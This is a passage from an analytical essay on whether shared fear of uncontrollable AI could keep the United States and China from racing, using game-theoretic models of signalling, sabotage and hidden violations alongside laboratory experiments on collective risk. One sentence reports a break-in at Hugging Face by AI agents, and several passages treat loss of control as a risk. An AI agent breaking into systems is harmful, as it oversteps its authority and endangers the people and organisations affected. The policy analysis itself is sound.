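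A joint statement on AI safety would be weak evidence of a government's intentions, since one planning to race could sign it too. Closing every advanced project would be convincing, but a frightened government would not risk it while unsure of its rival. Delaying one large training run for several months of safety tests might be convincing enough without being too risky. A government that fears haste wants the tests anyway, while one planning to race would lose time that it values highly. The delay could reassure a rival even without trust, but only if the rival can see it and be fairly sure that the engineers are not training another system elsewhere.

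*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests a different signal. A country that finds a way to keep AI under control could share it, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make a rival's systems safer and signal a wish to avoid a race. By Kydd's test, it is weak evidence of that wish, because a country intent on racing also wants its rival to keep control of its systems and could share the method without slowing down. Sharing could even encourage a race. In the RAND model, lowering the loss from a race from 30 to 10 gives two countries that were holding back a reason to race.

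Beijing can't infer much about American fear of uncontrollable AI from US sales of advanced chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes Washington's repeated loosening of its export controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced, and a government determined to win would hardly sell such chips to a rival. But a wish for export earnings would also explain the sales.

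Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for money. The computer assigned each player to be benign or hostile, told both players the odds that the other was benign, and varied the stakes of the first round. Benign players sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when those stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

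Cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicted, though. Benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes. When each player had only a one in three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, not governments, but they had two advantages over governments: they knew the exact odds and saw without error what the other player had done.

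### When one side is ahead

The leader and the follower can fear a race equally and still have different incentives to race. Take the RAND example again, with a prize of 100 for coming first, 20 for coming second and a loss of 30 from a race. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of coming first if both hold back. Racing alone raises this to 95 percent, a gain of only 4 points. For the follower, racing alone raises the chance from 10 to 50 percent. That is a gain of 32 points, which is more than the loss of 30, so the follower races.

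The danger now exists whatever the leader does. If racing raises the leader's chance from 50 to 80 percent, it races too. Although both sides were equally afraid and knew it, the leader ends with 54 points instead of 92 and the follower with 6 instead of 28.

In such a race, the follower has good reason to doubt the leader's warnings. A leader that is afraid and a leader that only wants to stay ahead both want the follower to slow down, so both would give the same warnings. The follower also learns little if the leader is willing to sign a limit that freezes both countries where they stand, because that limit preserves the lead. It would learn more if the leader gave up part of its advantage.

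The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States compete hard and then, if necessary, give up part of its lead to work on safety. If China believed this, it would have a reason to worry less about American haste. But he also wanted Washington to negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this assumes both that China would not start a war to prevent American dominance and that the American government would still care about safety after winning. China would have to believe both assumptions before the race was over.

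The leader can misjudge the follower too. The same paper cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing for lasting dominance through superhuman AI. Some of them may believe the story, and technology companies also have a commercial interest in it. The paper finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. It warns that a race, if one did begin, could encourage programmers to loosen restraints on their systems, citing several works that include a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

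### Sabotage instead of agreement

A government that fears its rival's AI project can try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this threat as a deterrent, so that neither power rushes ahead for fear that the other would sabotage the attempt. They doubt that fear of uncontrolled AI will restrain governments by itself. They warn that officials may accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative is to fall behind (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

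The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs. In the RAND example where a race subtracts only 10 points, a country gets 66 from racing alone and 60 from mutual restraint. If it expects sabotage to lower its payoff from racing alone by more than 6 points, it prefers restraint as long as its rival is restrained. This resembles enforcement without a treaty. But the saboteur has to find out in time that its rival is racing, and it has to rely on spying instead of agreed inspections. The sabotage would also have to work.

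*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that cyberattacks probably would not stop a rival's AI development. Bombing its data centres might, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to go to war over research that still looks harmless.

Countries may also sabotage each other rather than be deterred by the threat of sabotage. In the single-round version of his game, Root finds that mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. He then adds sudden breakthroughs that produce "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable. He thinks shared dangers could make cooperation possible, but they would have to outweigh a strong incentive to attack.

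In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller examines how a country could discourage such attacks. It can protect its projects so that an attack looks futile, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering the rival openness and shared technology. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection can include hiding facilities, but then the rival couldn't see any restraint inside them. Openness reassures a rival but may also show it what to attack.

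Mueller also stresses that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can do. In another chapter, James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces. If he is right, no country needs to attack a rival's AGI project to protect its own deterrent. But a government that believes otherwise may still attack, and such beliefs are hard to correct because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

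Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, and a government that fears sabotage has a reason to keep its work secret.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives one more reason to doubt that a preventive war is close, which is that policymakers tend to dismiss AI far beyond human ability as science fiction. The same disbelief leads them to underestimate the risk of losing control. That disbelief could disappear quickly if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and a government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The evidence that made both governments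 afraid enough to want a limit could also give one of them a reason to strike.

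## Models of repeated play: when hidden violations defeat cooperation

A country can punish a rival for racing by racing too, without bombing its data centres. If the two choose between racing and restraint many times, each can hold back until the other races, then race in response. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* that no authority stands above states to hold them to their promises. But repetition lets them enforce an agreement themselves, even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each can see what the other has done.

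### The threat of a future race

Suppose that in every round a country gets 3 points if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if they play only once. If they play repeatedly, each can use a strategy called the grim trigger, which means holding back until its rival races and then racing in every later round. Against this strategy, a country that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Cheating is worthwhile only if the country cares little about the future.

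The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player more on average than it can guarantee itself. Here, a country can guarantee itself 1 point by racing. The basic theorem requires that players see each other's past choices and never know which round is the last. It shows only that cooperation is possible, because permanent racing is also an equilibrium, as are lopsided deals in which one country holds back more often than the other.

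Repeated play no longer sustains cooperation if both countries know which round is the last. Suppose the game ends after round ten. Neither country has anything to lose by racing in that round, so both race. Their choices in round nine then can't affect round ten, so they race in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Enough fear would prevent this by making each round an assurance game, in which both countries can show restraint even in the last round.

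Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives little weight to the last-round problem because it can disappear if the players are unsure when the game will end. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive either. But a government whose engineers report that they are a few months from building it may think it is in the last round, and its rival may suspect this.

### When a violation may go unseen

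Let *w* be the weight a country gives to the next round, so that at *w* = 0.9 a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. Let *m* be the probability that the rival detects a violation. A country that secretly races for one round gains 5 − 3 = 2. If the rival finds out, both race for ever and the cheater loses 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2*w* + 2*w*² + …, or 2*w*/(1 − *w*), today. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

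2 ≤ *m* × 2*w*/(1 − *w*), or equivalently *w* ≥ 2/(2 + 2*m*).

| Chance of detecting a violation | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |

Cheating for many rounds instead of one doesn't change these thresholds, because a cheater who has escaped notice faces the same choice in the next round.

The calculation assumes that the rival discovers a violation before the next round or never, and that it never suspects an innocent country. It also assumes that the rival can't infer the violation from its own payoff, even though that has fallen from 3 to 0. This makes sense only if the harm shows up much later. Finally, it assumes that a round of cheating leaves the cheater no stronger than before.

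If the race has a 10 percent chance each round of ending for good, with nothing left to win or lose, even a perfectly patient country can't give the next round a weight above 0.9. Restraint requires a weight of 0.91 when the chance of detection is 0.1, so it fails. For restraint to hold, the chance of detection has to be at least one in nine. If the race had a one in three chance of ending each round, the chance of detection would have to be at least one half.

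Greater fear can make up for some of this. If both countries value mutual racing at −3 instead of 1, while racing alone is still worth 5, detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 6 points a round. (Restraint against a racing rival must then be worth less than −3, or the threat to race in response would not be credible.) The required weight becomes 2/(2 + 6*m*). With a detection chance of 0.1, that is 0.77, so restraint survives the 10 percent risk of an ending. But if *m* is zero, no amount of fear of a mutual race is enough, because undetected cheating never triggers one.

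### RAND's many-round model

In the RAND model of a single decision, a country whose rival holds back will also hold back if *c*, the danger that racing creates, exceeds *g*, the gain from a better chance of reaching AGI first. Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability, here called *q*, and ends the game. If AGI does not arrive, each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and chooses again. The return is *H* if both hold back, *M* if both race and *L* for a country racing alone.

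In the simpler version, each country picks one policy and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

*g* − *c* < (*H* − *L*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

The last term is the average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives. With *g* = 16 and *c* = 10, the single-decision game would end in a race. If *q* is 0.1, there are nine such rounds on average, and restraint holds if it earns at least 0.67 points more per round than racing alone. If *q* is 0.5, it must earn at least 6 points more. In this version, repeated rounds make restraint easier to sustain only if careful development is also more profitable before AGI arrives. If hurried products bring in more money, restraint is harder to sustain than in the single-decision game.

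In the other version, countries use the grim trigger. Restraint then holds if

*c* + (*H* − *M*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* > *qg* + (1 − *q*)(*L* − *M*).

The left side is what the cheater loses by starting a race that lasts until AGI arrives, and the right side is what it gains from one round's head start. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition simplifies to *c* > *qg*. At *q* = 0.1, *c* has to exceed only 1.6 instead of 16. The threshold is lower because the head start matters only if AGI arrives in that round, whereas the race that follows will eventually expose both countries to the danger. A fear far too weak to stop a race in a single decision can therefore sustain restraint over many rounds.

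This is good news for the claim that fear is enough, but it assumes that the rival always notices. Suppose the rival notices with probability *m*, and leave interim returns out again. With probability *q* AGI arrives during the secret round and the cheater nets *g* − *c*. With probability (1 − *q*)*m* it does not arrive, the rival notices, and the race that follows costs the cheater *c*. Restraint holds if *q*(*g* − *c*) is less than (1 − *q*)*mc*. With *g* at 16, *c* has to be larger than these values:

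| Chance that the rival notices | AGI has a 10% chance each round | AGI has a 50% chance each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

Two governments that put the danger at 10 could keep an agreement while AGI is distant, even if each would catch only one violation in ten. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in each round, they would need to catch at least six in ten. When violations are completely hidden, repeated play has the same threshold for cooperation as a single decision.

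Abraham and colleagues keep the probability of AGI constant, though they acknowledge that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If it rises, an agreement that was stable at first could become unstable even if neither government becomes less afraid. Racing in their model also affects only who reaches AGI first, not how soon it arrives.

### Suspicion of an innocent country

In the models so far, a country that keeps its word never looks guilty. But a sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use could mean a forbidden training run or more customers. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem in cartels. The firms have agreed to limit production, but none can see how much the others produce. If the price drops, someone may have cheated or demand may be weak. The firms can keep the cartel going if, whenever the price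 falls too far, they compete freely for a fixed period and then return to the agreement. Price wars break out even though nobody cheats, because firms would cheat if a low price had no consequences.

The same thing can happen with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the next round has a weight of 0.9, and an alarm goes off in 25 percent of rounds with a violation and 5 percent of rounds without one. If the first alarm leads to permanent racing, restraint has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 rounds, even if both sides are honest.

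A shorter punishment lets the countries recover, but it has to be long enough to deter cheating. In this example, the minimum is 13 rounds of racing after each alarm. Two honest governments would then average 20 rounds of restraint followed by 13 of racing, so they would spend about 40 percent of their time in a race. If only 1 percent of innocent rounds raised an alarm, seven rounds of racing would be enough, and these punishments would occur about once in a hundred rounds. If 10 percent did, no punishment would deter cheating, because the reward for complying would be too small.

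A cartel can survive a price war and resume cooperating, but thirteen rounds of racing might produce AGI, so the United States and China might never get the chance to return to restraint.

Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated arms races in which states have a biased view of their rival's moves. They observe that a larger bias than the one they used would make it almost impossible to cooperate through actions alone, and that a smaller one would be historically naive. They also examine cautious reciprocity, in which a state answers a concession with a smaller one. For example, a state that has been neither adding nor cutting missiles might answer a cut of ten with a cut of five. This limits the loss if the rival's cut is a trick, but two cautious states will take longer to restore trust after a mistake.

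They also cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that limited what the United States would lose by trusting the Soviet Union too soon. The United States would temporarily take half its nuclear forces out of action, and make the change permanent if the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks. Part of the plan was to send submarines to the Antarctic, which the other side could easily see. A temporary halt in AI training could follow this pattern, but only if the other side's halt were as easy to see.

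A country may also violate an agreement without its government choosing to. In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson list problems of control among the sources of uncertainty in arms races, alongside imperfect intelligence and deliberate deception. An AI company might break a limit without its government's knowledge. Punishing the country for this could destroy a useful agreement, but accepting ignorance as an excuse every time would encourage governments to cheat through their companies.

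It also matters whether both sides know when one of them suspects a violation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated game in which countries may misread each other's actions. If both can see the mistaken signal, countries that want peace eventually return to cooperation. If only one can see it, they may fall into permanent conflict, and this can happen with substantial probability even if misreadings are very rare. For example, American analysts might misread an intelligence report, leading the United States to speed up its AI development. China knows that it kept its promise, so it sees the American move as an unprovoked violation. A shared way of reporting suspicions could therefore help even if it made neither side better at detecting violations.

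### A long future helps enforcement but delays agreement

A longer future makes an agreement easier to enforce because a cheater has more to lose, but Fearon argues that it also makes an agreement harder to reach. Governments have to choose a deal before they can keep it, and they usually disagree about which one to choose. For example, the country ahead in AI might want both sides to freeze where they are, while the other wants room to catch up first.

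In his model, two states each hold out for the deal they prefer, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives way. In one example, they discount the future by 10 percent a year, and the better deal is worth about 20 percent more than the worse one. In the least efficient equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. By his formula, a discount rate of 2 percent would lengthen the average wait to five years. Patient governments expect to live with the terms for a long time, so they value better terms more, and they lose less by waiting.

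Fear has the opposite effect because it increases the harm from having no agreement. In the same example, doubling that harm for both countries halves the average wait. A belief that AGI is near could also speed up the talks, since good terms are worth less if they apply only briefly. But that short horizon also makes the agreement harder to enforce.

A frightened government also has a reason to look calm in negotiations. When neither state knows how badly the other needs a deal, the one that suffers less without it holds out longer and is more likely to get its way. But in Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race models, a government that could prove its fear might prevent the race.

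Fearon applies this reasoning to the early Cold War. In a memo of June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He thought the arms race was costly, but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. An American official who believes that Chinese laboratories will eventually fall behind for lack of advanced chips could reason the same way, even while fearing a loss of control over AI.

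If governments expect no deal to be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political reasons, or not bargain at all. He draws on *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argue that states make agreements only as demanding as they can enforce. So if governments kept modest promises on AI, that would be little evidence that they could keep a limit on development.

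### Why AI strains these models

A cheater gains more the longer the other side takes to detect the violation and respond, and Fearon's model includes this delay directly. Suppose a year of cheating alone is worth 5, mutual cooperation 3, mutual cheating 1 and being cheated 0, and governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. Fearon's condition then allows a delay of almost seven years before cheating becomes worthwhile. If the contest also has an even chance of ending each year, the two governments would have only about ten months to notice a violation and respond.

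In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds that the time to respond to a violation may shrink during the agreement. In the paper's main example, a leader and a follower six months behind both pause their most advanced work, but the computing power available to them doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, while one that restarted two years in would need only 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a violation takes more monitoring, and after almost 19 months the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause.

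If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause couldn't begin. These figures are not forecasts, because they come from an invented scenario in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. They do show that an agreement could become unworkable even if both governments stayed just as frightened. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout Gan's model.

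If cheating produces a decisive lead, the rival may also lose the ability to punish it. Fearon similarly notes that in civil wars, a faction that breaks a power-sharing agreement may permanently cripple its opponents. Suppose each secret round of racing has a probability *k* of giving the cheater such a lead, after which it gets 5 points in every round. If the attempt fails and the rival always finds out, the cheater gets 1 point a round from then on. For a perfectly patient country, cheating is worthwhile if 5*k* + (1 − *k*) is more than 3, which means *k* must be above one half. If the rival detects only one violation in four, a failed attempt leaves the cheater with an average of 2.5 points a round, and cheating is worthwhile once *k* is above one fifth.

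Patience does not reliably sustain cooperation here as it does in the folk theorem, because a more patient country also places more value on a permanent lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using features built into AI chips to support agreements, therefore compares agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies only on verification may look less stable by this measure, because a country could suddenly abandon it and race openly.

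A country that can still punish a violation may be unwilling to, because the punishment in these models is a race, which both sides fear. In the RAND model, the threat is credible unless the danger added by a second racer outweighs what that racer could hope to gain. If it does, a rival that knows this can cheat without worrying about the response. Gan avoids the problem by assuming that winning back a lost position is worth the extra risk and cost. If it isn't, the country needs another penalty, such as a trade embargo, that doesn't make its own AI more dangerous.

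### Conditions that favour restraint

Gradual progress makes restraint easier. If AI improves in small steps, one hidden step brings only a small advantage, and the other side has more chances to notice before the lead becomes decisive. Suppose the earlier payoffs stay the same except that a round of cheating gains 0.5 points instead of 2. With a detection chance of 0.1, each country would then need to give the next round a weight of only 0.71, instead of 0.91, for restraint to hold. Gradual progress also gives both countries more time to benefit from restraint, as long as they do better in the meantime by holding back together than by racing together.

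Linking the agreement to other issues gives a cheater more to lose. Suppose the two countries also have a trade arrangement worth 2 points a round to each, and would cancel it after a violation. A country caught cheating would then lose 4 points a round instead of 2. At a detection chance of 0.1, the weight they must place on the future falls from 0.91 to 0.83, so patient countries could keep the agreement despite a 10 percent chance each round that the race ends. But a false alarm would now destroy the trade arrangement as well.

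Fear itself has a stronger effect when each step of a race adds to the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

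In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms race if the risk is low. At intermediate levels, racing and a slower pace are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm can do better by pausing even without a promise from its rival. Among results on repeated play, this one best supports the claim that fear is enough. It requires each side to believe that a disaster would ruin it too, and in the main version of the model each can see the other's progress. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and the slower pace becomes harder to sustain.

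## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms slow down because a disaster would ruin them both, and because each calculates correctly and expects the other to do the same. Real people may not calculate this way, so economists have run experiments that give people money and expose them to a shared danger. Most of these experiments are about climate change, but the choice resembles restraint in AI because each player must decide whether to give something up so that everyone can avoid a loss.

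### How often groups avert a danger they understand

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, or €20 per player, players kept whatever money they had left. If the account fell short, they risked losing all of that remaining money.

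| Chance of loss if the group fails | Kept if all pay an equal share | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

People cooperated more when the danger was greater. The failures in the bottom two rows are unsurprising because paying was no better than gambling when the risk was 50 percent, and much worse when it was 10 percent. The top row counts more against the claim that fear is enough, because half the groups failed even though everyone could expect to keep five times as much by cooperating.

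Those players couldn't talk to each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used almost the same game but let players propose a group target and pledge a contribution, at the start and again halfway through. The pledges were not binding, and failure cost each player 90 percent of their remaining money. Nine of ten groups reached the target. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and slightly different penalties.

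In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) directly tested the effect of pledges and gave some groups an unequal start. A computer made the first three rounds of contributions. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "poor" with €28 each and the "rich" with €40. A group that missed its contribution target had a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

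| Groups that succeeded | No pledges | Two rounds of pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each condition, even the rise from two to six successful groups could be chance. The behaviour of the rich players is more informative. In the first round that players controlled, the rich gave an average of €3.17 in unequal groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more. If AI is similar, an agreement may depend on an early concession from the country that is ahead, even though that country is less likely to think it should make one.

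Cultural differences may matter less than expected. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games with a fixed target, players knew exactly how much would keep them safe, but nobody knows how far AI development can go before people lose control. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined uncertainty about the threshold for disaster separately from uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be.

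In one experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost money. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, though neither was binding.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
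|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. It also made players less honest. With the threshold uncertain and the loss fixed, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but bought less than half that number. About 82 percent bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent had bought at least as many as they pledged when the threshold was known.

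Suppose a group has bought enough chips to be safe and one player considers leaving out an expensive one. This saves the player €0.95, the price minus the €0.05 return. If the threshold is known and the group has just reached it, leaving out the chip costs the player €15, so the player buys it. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, an average loss of €0.15, so the player leaves it out, and so do the others. The group is worse off because one missing chip costs its ten members a total of €2.

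A known threshold therefore creates an assurance game, and a very uncertain one creates a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change the type of game, because the average loss is still €15. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by what a player saves by keeping a chip, which here is 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

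Barrett and Dannenberg tested this dividing line with 500 students, 100 for each of five thresholds, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). The figures in the first and last rows below are the same as those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
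|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the disaster. Every group in the next two rows suffered it.

This suggests that limits on AI would be hard to maintain. A government that allows one more large training run keeps most of the benefit, while the run may add only slightly to the chance of catastrophe, since nobody knows which run would be one too many. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control of AI would be terrible, yet each decide that its own next run was worth the risk.

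But by the same formula, fear of a larger loss could make cooperation possible, because players can tolerate a wider range of possible thresholds as the loss grows. If disaster had cost each player €95 instead of €15, full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that expects loss of control to end in human extinction might consider the loss large enough to offset its uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test losses of that size, and in their model contributing nothing is always an equilibrium too, so each side would still need to expect restraint from the other.

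Repeated play also seems to reduce the effect of an uncertain threshold. When Hurlstone and colleagues told groups that the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, average contributions fell from $119 to $101, a much smaller drop than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-decision game. Three of ten groups gave at least $120, compared with nine of ten when players knew the threshold was $120.

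Other groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Four of ten reached $120 when the new range was $84 to $156, and seven of ten did when it was $108 to $132. The second result is encouraging, although it was not statistically significantly different from three in ten. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower range reached $132, which would have made them completely safe and required just $22 from each player.

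A frightening incident is not necessarily a warning of this kind. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents gave governments a reason to worry, but it didn't show how much further development could safely go. Unlike the players, governments don't even know the odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when the odds are also unknown, while others find no significant difference.

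Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of "relying exclusively on the fear of dangerous climate change". Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join.

### Assurance games in the laboratory

Even when nobody gains by cheating, people may not trust each other enough to cooperate. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people chose numbers from 1 to 7. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, but the groups quickly slid to 1, according to *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments.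 *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or players' doubts about what the others will do.

The United States and China have an advantage here because there are only two of them. Players paired in this game reached the best outcome when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but not when their partners kept changing.

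Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) had pairs play a simpler game, which Devetag and Ortmann describe. The safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did, so it was worth making only if a player was at least 80 percent sure the partner would make it too. Without communication, pairs commonly failed to get the 1,000 points. Failures were still significant when only one player could send a message, but disappeared when both could.

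Talk worked impressively well in that game, but the game made honesty easy. A player who intended to choose safely got 800 points whatever the partner did, so had no reason to mislead the partner. In an AI race, as in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, even a country that intends to race has a reason to promise restraint. The economist Robert Aumann predicted that talk would be less credible in such games. Later experiments supported his prediction with a version in which the safe choice paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not.

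Raymond Battalio and colleagues (2001) varied how much players lost by misjudging their partner. Players settled into a pattern faster when they stood to lose more, and Devetag and Ortmann conclude from this and similar work that smaller losses from mistakes help people reach the better outcome. A government that thinks the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser would expect to lose a great deal by misjudging its rival.

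Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless think that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In one experiment they cite, people played 75 rounds in which the value of the safe choice kept changing. Even when the safe choice was worth more than half of the best payoff, 65 percent of choices in the first ten rounds were risky, rising to about 90 percent in the last ten. This supports optimism about two governments that deal with each other often and have time to learn. But those players could lose several rounds and still learn to coordinate, while a country exploited once in a race to AGI may not get another chance.

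### An experiment framed as an AI race

Few experiments ask people to race towards a technology. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. After the fifth round, the race had a one in five chance of ending each round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

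A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of this was the share of its choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but there was almost no difference. A separate test of how much risk people generally liked to take did not predict their choices.

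The payoffs help to explain this. The greater danger made a full race far worse but hardly changed the gain from a single unsafe choice against a rival who always chose safely. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safely would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafely would average 27 at the 60 percent level and only 7 at the 90 percent level. But against an always-safe rival, one unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, which raised a player's average earnings to about 103 points at 60 percent and 99 at 90 percent.

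Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. People were more likely to choose unsafely after their rival had done so. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled for players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safely. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Both findings are plausible for states, but a new experiment would need to confirm them.

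The game also put only the reckless winner's own money at risk, whereas an AI beyond human control could harm the rival as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a first-mover advantage than of how they respond to a shared fear.

### From students to governments

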